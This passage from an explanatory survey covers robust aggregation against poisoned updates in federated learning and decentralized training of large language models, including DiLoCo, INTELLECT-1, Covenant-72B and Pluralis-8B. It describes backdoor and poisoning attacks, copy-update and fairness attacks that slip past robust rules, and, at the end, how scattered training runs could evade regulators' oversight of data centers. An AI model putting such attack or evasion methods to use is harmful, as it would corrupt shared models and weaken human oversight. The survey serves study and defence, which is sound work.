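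Their 2020 scheme tests the gradients directly. Each party sets aside 20% of its data and uses it to measure its model's accuracy with and without another party's gradients. But the scoring formula barely separates small contributors from free riders. If a party's gradients raise accuracy from 88% to 90%, its score for that round is 0.52 before rescaling, while a party whose gradients have no effect gets 0.50.

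### Poisoning and robust averaging

Poisoning means corrupting the joint model through one's contribution. A party can train on altered data, such as scans with the wrong labels, or alter its update directly. It may want to make the model worse in general or plant a backdoor, which causes errors only on certain inputs. Researchers use the term "Byzantine" for a party that may send anything, after a classic problem about treacherous generals. Such a party need not be malicious, since a badly calibrated scanner or mixed-up labels can also produce harmful updates.

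A plain average offers no protection against sabotage, because a single party can move it as far as it likes by sending a large enough number. Suppose four parties send the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 100 for one parameter. The mean is 25.75, but the median is 1.05 and would stay there even if the last value rose to a million.

The median is one of several robust rules, which differ in how many parties they need:

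| Rule | How it combines updates | Parties needed to tolerate one bad party |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest | 3 |
| Krum | Picks the whole update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours | 5 |
| Bulyan | Uses Krum to choose candidates, then trims and averages them | 7 |

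Another rule, centered clipping, shortens updates that lie too far from a reference point, so that an extreme one has only a limited effect.

These rules work best when harmful updates are outliers. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that keep the model's overall accuracy normal while making it less fair to some groups. The harmful updates then look like those from honest parties, so a rule that measures only distance will accept them.

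### Honest outliers

Robust rules can also fail when nobody attacks. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which about half the parties hold the value 1 and the rest hold −1. The true average is close to 0, but the median is 1 or −1, depending on which side has one more party, so it ignores almost half of the honest parties.

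They then trained a digit classifier with 20 honest parties, using data with many more examples of some digits than others. With IID data, the median reached 97.72% accuracy and the plain mean 98.79%. When the parties' data differed, the median fell to 80.36%, while the mean reached 98.75% and centered clipping 98.78%. However, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that centered clipping can also become biased when the data differ greatly and many updates are outliers.

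An attacker can exploit this weakness by copying an honest party's update. When 5 of 25 parties did so, accuracy on non-IID data was 64.27% with the median and 92.73% with the mean. No filter can tell the copies from the genuine update, because they are identical.

Bucketing, the remedy proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, averages updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule. The group averages differ less than the individual updates, so the rule excludes fewer honest parties. But one bad update corrupts its whole group's average, so groups of two can double the share of bad inputs.

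*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested robust rules on data from real medical centres: four hospitals with heart patients, six regions with breast cancer patients and six centres with skin images. Krum and Bulyan need more than four parties, so the heart hospitals could not use them. Bucketing is impossible with four parties and leaves only three groups with six.

The median and similar rules gave less influence to whichever centre sent the most unusual updates. Among the heart hospitals, that was the smallest centre, which had 6% of the training data. In the other two collaborations, it was usually a larger centre, so the rules gave less weight to some of the parties with the most to contribute.

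Weighting the parties by their data creates a different problem, because a party with more than half the data determines the weighted median. This median is the value with half the total weight on either side. One skin centre had 53.4% of the training images, so the median always equalled that centre's value, whatever the other five sent. Hospital C in the earlier example has exactly half of the scans, which puts it at the threshold for the same power.

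Malkani also compared each attack with a run in which the attacking centre was absent. When the largest skin centre attacked, accuracy under rules that ignored size fell by 7.5 to 10.4 points because the centre's honest images were missing, and by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack. Under rules that depended on the weights, the attack itself lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points. A robust rule can therefore limit the damage from a large hospital, but it cannot replace the hospital's data. The models were all linear, so the exact drops in accuracy may not carry over to deep networks.

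### Robustness and hidden updates

Secure aggregation prevents the server from comparing individual updates, which it has to do to find a bad one. In the example with four values, the server would receive only their sum, 103. It could detect that something is wrong, but it could not identify who is responsible or compute the median. If the saboteur sent 2 instead of 100, the server might not detect a problem at all.

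The parties can compute a robust rule under encryption, but *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) calls the computing overhead prohibitive. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) reduces the computation by using two servers, one holding the masked updates and the other the masks. The servers weight each update by how closely its direction matches a reference gradient, and give no weight to an update that points the opposite way. Neither server sees an individual update unmasked, but the two could remove the masks by combining what they hold.

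Differential privacy interferes with robustness in another way. If the parties add noise to their own updates, the honest updates spread out and a bad one is harder to spot. Earlier work proved a resulting trade-off between robustness, privacy and how well training minimizes the loss. However, *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) found that when the noise is already strong, adding more reduces the generalization error. A small generalization error does not make a model accurate, since a very noisy model may do equally badly on training data and on new data.

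### How many bad parties are too many?

Training with a server can tolerate dishonest parties only if they make up less than half of the total. If half of the parties send 1 and the other half send 100, the server cannot determine which half is honest.

The limit is lower when honest parties have different data. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that with f bad parties out of n, no method can guarantee a good model unless

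f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Here B measures how much the honest parties' disagreement grows with the size of their average gradient. The limit is one half if B is 0, one third if B is 1 and one sixth if B is 2. The proof constructs two situations in which the server receives the same updates but different parties are honest. Any model the server chooses is therefore bad in at least one of the two situations.

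Some error can be unavoidable even below the limit. For the class of losses in their proof, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to

G² · f / (n − (2 + B²) · f)

where G measures the disagreement that remains even when the average gradient is zero. With ten parties and B = 0, four bad parties make this bound 16 times as large as one does.

A trusted server with its own clean data can do better, because it can test the updates on that data. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) needs only one honest party besides the server. But if the server's data do not represent all the hospitals' patients, this test could again penalize an honest hospital with unusual cases.

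Peer networks tolerate fewer bad parties, partly because a bad party can send different values to different neighbours. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) proves that a network in which everyone is connected to everyone can tolerate bad parties only if they make up less than a third of the total. The paper's practical rule, which limits how far any neighbour's model can shift a party's own, tolerates up to about a fifth.

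In sparser networks, the limit depends on the connections between the honest parties. If all links have a weight of 1, a guarantee based on connectivity requires

2b < μ₂

where b is the largest number of bad neighbours that any honest party has, and μ₂, the algebraic connectivity, is larger when the honest parties are better connected. For ten honest parties that are all connected to each other, μ₂ is 10, so each can have up to four bad neighbours. If the ten form a ring, μ₂ is only 0.38, and even one bad neighbour is too many. Training on such a ring will not necessarily fail, but this kind of guarantee no longer covers it.

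Three hospitals with a server could tolerate one bad member if their data are similar enough for B to be below 1. Without a server, they would need at least four members for any guarantee of tolerating one bad member, and at least six to get that guarantee from Gaucher and colleagues' practical rule.

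## What changes when parties share computing power instead of data?

Parties can pool their chips instead of their data. They usually do this to train a large language model. Most of the text for it is public, so nobody needs to hide it, but they lack enough fast chips in one place. A volunteer may own a single graphics card, and even the largest companies are outgrowing single data centers because of limits on power and cooling, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026).

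The main obstacle is the slow connection between sites. Servers in a data center exchange tens of gigabytes per second, while a typical internet connection carries a thousandth of that or less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model with 671 billion parameters over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years if the computers exchanged full gradients after every step.

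In this field, "decentralized" often means only that the chips are in different places or have different owners. Many of these systems still have a central coordinator.

### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging to this problem at Google DeepMind. A "worker" in their method is a group of chips with fast links to one another, such as a small data center. Each worker has a full copy of the model and its own share of the text. Training goes as follows:

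1. Every worker starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. It trains for several hundred steps, typically 500, without contacting the others. For these inner steps it uses AdamW, a standard optimizer that adapts the step length for each parameter.
3. Worker i ends up with parameters θᵢ and computes the difference θ − θᵢ.
4. The workers average their differences. The result, Δ, is called the outer gradient.
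5. An outer optimizer uses Δ to update θ, and the next round begins.

If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ, the new model would be the average of the workers' models, as in federated averaging with equal weights. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the earlier updates:

v ← βv + Δ,  θ ← θ − α(Δ + βv)

Suppose a parameter is 5.0 and two workers return 4.8 and 4.6. They have lowered it by 0.3 on average, so federated averaging would set it to 4.7. With α = 0.7, β = 0.9 and v starting at 0, DiLoCo sets it to about 4.6. If the workers lower it by another 0.3 on average in the next round, DiLoCo lowers it by 0.57, because momentum speeds up changes that continue in the same direction from round to round. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly in their tests.

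DiLoCo was compared with ordinary training on a model of 150 million parameters. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Method | Time | Computation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, exchanging gradients at every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers, synchronizing every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
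| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat ordinary training that used the same time and computation, but it did not beat one worker that trained eight times as long. Douillard and colleagues tuned the outer optimizer and left the other settings unchanged, so tuning might also have improved ordinary training. Giving each worker text on different topics did no lasting harm, with a final perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.08 when the text was divided randomly.

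Adding workers eventually becomes inefficient. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one worker to eight lowers the model's quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computation as one data center to train an equally good model.

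### How much traffic does this save?

Take a model with 10 billion parameters of 32 bits each, so that a full update is 40 gigabytes. Suppose each worker uploads 1 gigabit per second, one training step takes 23 seconds, and the chips wait while the data travel. These are the figures for 500 steps, counting uploads only:

| | Synchronizing every step | Synchronizing every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
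| Uploads per worker | 20 terabytes | 40 gigabytes |
| Time spent uploading | 44 hours | 5.3 minutes |
| Time spent computing | 3.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Share of time the chips are busy | 7% | 97% |

Rounding each value to 8 bits cuts the traffic by another factor of four, for a total saving of 2,000 times.

DiLoCo still makes all the workers wait for a common average. Gossip training avoids this. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) combined it with many local steps and an outer optimizer. The resulting method was competitive with DiLoCo and did much better when some links were slower than others. *SPICE* (2026) found that when bandwidth is very limited, sending fewer values to more neighbours works better than the reverse.

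### Runs with full copies of the model

The first large test over the internet was INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 providers contributed computers on three continents, with up to 14 computers of eight chips each running at a time. Synchronizing only every 100 steps and rounding the updates to 8 bits cut traffic 400-fold. The chips were busy 83% of the time across continents and 96% when all of them were in the United States.

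In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues followed with *Covenant-72B*, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Anyone with the hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did over the course of the run.

The participants synchronized every 30 steps but compressed their updates much more than in INTELLECT-1. From every block of 4,096 values, each participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits in the uncompressed block. Each participant kept what it had not sent and added most of it to its next update, so small changes could accumulate until they were large enough to send.

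Lidin and colleagues report that synchronization took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, on connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload, and downloading 19 others would take about ten minutes. The participants may have had faster connections or transferred data while they trained.

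The table shows each model's average score on seven multiple-choice tests run by Lidin and colleagues. The last three models were trained in ordinary data centers.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 57.7 |
| Consilience (2025), trained over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 69.6 |
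| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 61.3 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B matched K2 and came close to LLaMA-2-70B with little more than half the computation. But the models were trained on different texts, and Covenant-72B benefited from newer data and training recipes, so the table cannot show how much the slow links reduced quality. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls Covenant-72B a bit old-fashioned by 2026 standards.

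### Runs that split the model

Cruz points out in *Orion-100B* that a participant in Covenant-72B needs hardware that costs about $50 an hour to rent. Pipeline training lets people join with a single graphics card by giving each computer only a few of the model's layers. A computer runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the outputs to a computer with the next layers. The gradients then travel back the same way, much as in split learning. Several computers hold copies of each group of layers, so another can take over if one drops out.

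The outputs cross the internet for every batch, so they have to be small. In Orion-100B, compression reduced them from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, the largest completed run of this kind described here. The model has 8.6 billion parameters, split into seven stages, and was trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Contributors supplied 330 computers, most with consumer graphics cards, and training continued as computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed 63% as many tokens as a data center with the same theoretical computing power would. Its training loss stayed close to that of an ordinary run, which is better evidence of quality than a comparison with unrelated models. Pluralis, the company behind the model, had earlier used more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards to train a model with 7.5 billion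 parameters.

Orion-100B is larger than Covenant-72B but far from fully trained. Cruz's team at Macrocosmos split a model with 100 billion parameters into 16 stages and ran three copies on 48 chips in five US data centers. Training was about 65% as fast as on chips in one place. The team stopped after 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run shows that the system works, but it was too short to establish whether it produces a good model. At about 9,000 tokens per second, the system would need almost four years to process the 1.1 trillion tokens used to train Covenant-72B.

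Cruz also argues that Orion is cheaper to join because one full copy of the model runs on 16 older chips for $20 an hour. That is less per hour than eight B200 chips, but the B200s have more than three times the peak speed of the 16 older chips, so they may well be cheaper per token.

CrowdGPT, a volunteer project at a much earlier stage, was preparing in December 2026 to train a small model on participants' own computers. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* describes a network of about 657 million parameters that anyone can download. The parameters are still random numbers, so there is no trained model yet to compare with one trained in the ordinary way.

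### Runs by a single company

Large companies have an easier task because they can use faster private links and choose their own hardware. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, across two data centers about 1,000 km apart, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site.

DiLoCo's successors aim to pool computing power over ordinary bandwidth. Import AI (2025) describes DiLoCoX, whose developers partly trained a model with 107 billion parameters over simulated links of 1 gigabit per second. Training was 357 times as fast as with synchronization at every step.

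*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The sites did not have to wait for one another, so a failure at one did not stop the rest. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. In a simulation with frequent hardware failures, 88% of the system's capacity went into useful training, compared with 27% for ordinary training.

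The method can also combine different generations of chips in one training run, such as Google's TPU v6e and TPU v5p. According to Douillard, models trained on chips of different speeds performed as well as those trained on a single type of chip. A company can therefore keep using its older chips, which gives it more computing power for training.

### How far can internet training scale?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a thousandth as many as the largest frontier runs. The computation used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years.

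Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend will last, because projects would have to attract far more chips. It considers two precedents:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. In 100 days, that would be enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the frontier models of 2023 and 2024.
- The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for an AI data center that could carry out a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

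Epoch AI concludes that training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but probably will not catch up with the frontier this decade.

Epoch AI appears to overstate the speed of Covenant AI's network, which it puts at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 8 × 10¹⁶ with 20 participants, which would make a frontier data center almost 4,000 times as fast. The lower figure also fits Epoch AI's range better, since Folding@home's peak was 30 times that figure.

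The open runs of 2026 described above have not continued the 20-fold growth. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs, and Pluralis-8B used about 2.6 × 10²².

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, may scale more easily. Scattered computers can generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model, while a smaller group uses the scored answers to update it. INTELLECT-2 was trained this way, with more than 800 computers generating answers, according to Epoch AI. Generating answers took four times as much computation as updating the model. However, this method starts from an already trained model.

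### Who holds the model?

In DiLoCo and Covenant-72B, every worker has the whole model. This makes it hard for any one owner to take the model away from the others, but it doesn't give participants an equal say in training. In each round of Covenant-72B, a program called a validator selects which participants' updates to use. It checks whether an update lowers the loss and whether it helps more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, which helps expose copied work. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates per round and the validator accepted about 17. The developers chose the text and changed the learning rate during the run.

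Pipeline training can prevent participants from obtaining the whole model. Avraham and colleagues write that no party has all the parameters of Pluralis-8B, because each participant holds only one stage. They want the people who supply the computing power to own the model together and earn money from it, which would be difficult if anyone could copy it. *FoMoE* (2026) also avoids full copies of the model by using a mixture of experts.

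Seven participants with different stages could defeat this protection by putting the model together, and so could one person who managed to join with a computer in each stage. Avraham and colleagues mention a further technique meant to prevent anyone from extracting the parameters. Splitting the model limited contributors more than it limited Pluralis, which hosted the service that saved the model's state during the run and so could presumably assemble all the stages. Pluralis also ran the program that admitted new computers and assigned them to stages.

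### Does scattered training weaken oversight?

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on finding the data centers where companies train the most capable models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that these sites are easy to detect and belong to a few organizations. It warns that companies can get around such regulation by spreading a training run over several sites, and that communities can do so by training over the internet with no central point of control.

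If a government inspected only sites with more than 10,000 advanced chips, a company could avoid inspection by splitting 100,000 chips across 20 sites of 5,000 each. A rule based on the company's total number of chips, or on the total computation in a training run, would still apply. Such a rule is harder to apply to hundreds of volunteers in different countries, because no one owns all the chips and an order to stop may reach only some of the volunteers. If every volunteer has a full copy of the model, the rest can continue training it.

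Frontier training will probably remain visible for now. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports researcher Ege Erdil's view that communication problems make it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. Training across several small data centers is more plausible. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the technology but expects frontier companies to avoid training over the open internet because they can afford more efficient data centers.

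Even when a very large training run is spread over several sites, each site needs a lot of power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, each of which would need more than 800 megawatts, about two thirds of the power used by one of the world's largest aluminium smelters. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they adopt this approach.

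Current open projects are also easy to find because they have to recruit strangers. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B had public dashboards, and Covenant-72B used a public blockchain. Regulators could approach the operators who admit participants or select updates, and the cloud companies that rent out the chips. A secret project could avoid publicity, but it would have more trouble gathering thousands of chips.

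These obstacles are weaker for models below the frontier. Covenant-72B needed only about 160 chips at a time, whereas Clark puts frontier runs at tens to hundreds of thousands. Better training methods also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If they cut it to a third every year, then after a little over six years an internet project could train a model with an ability that now takes 1,000 times as much computation as the project can gather, without adding chips.
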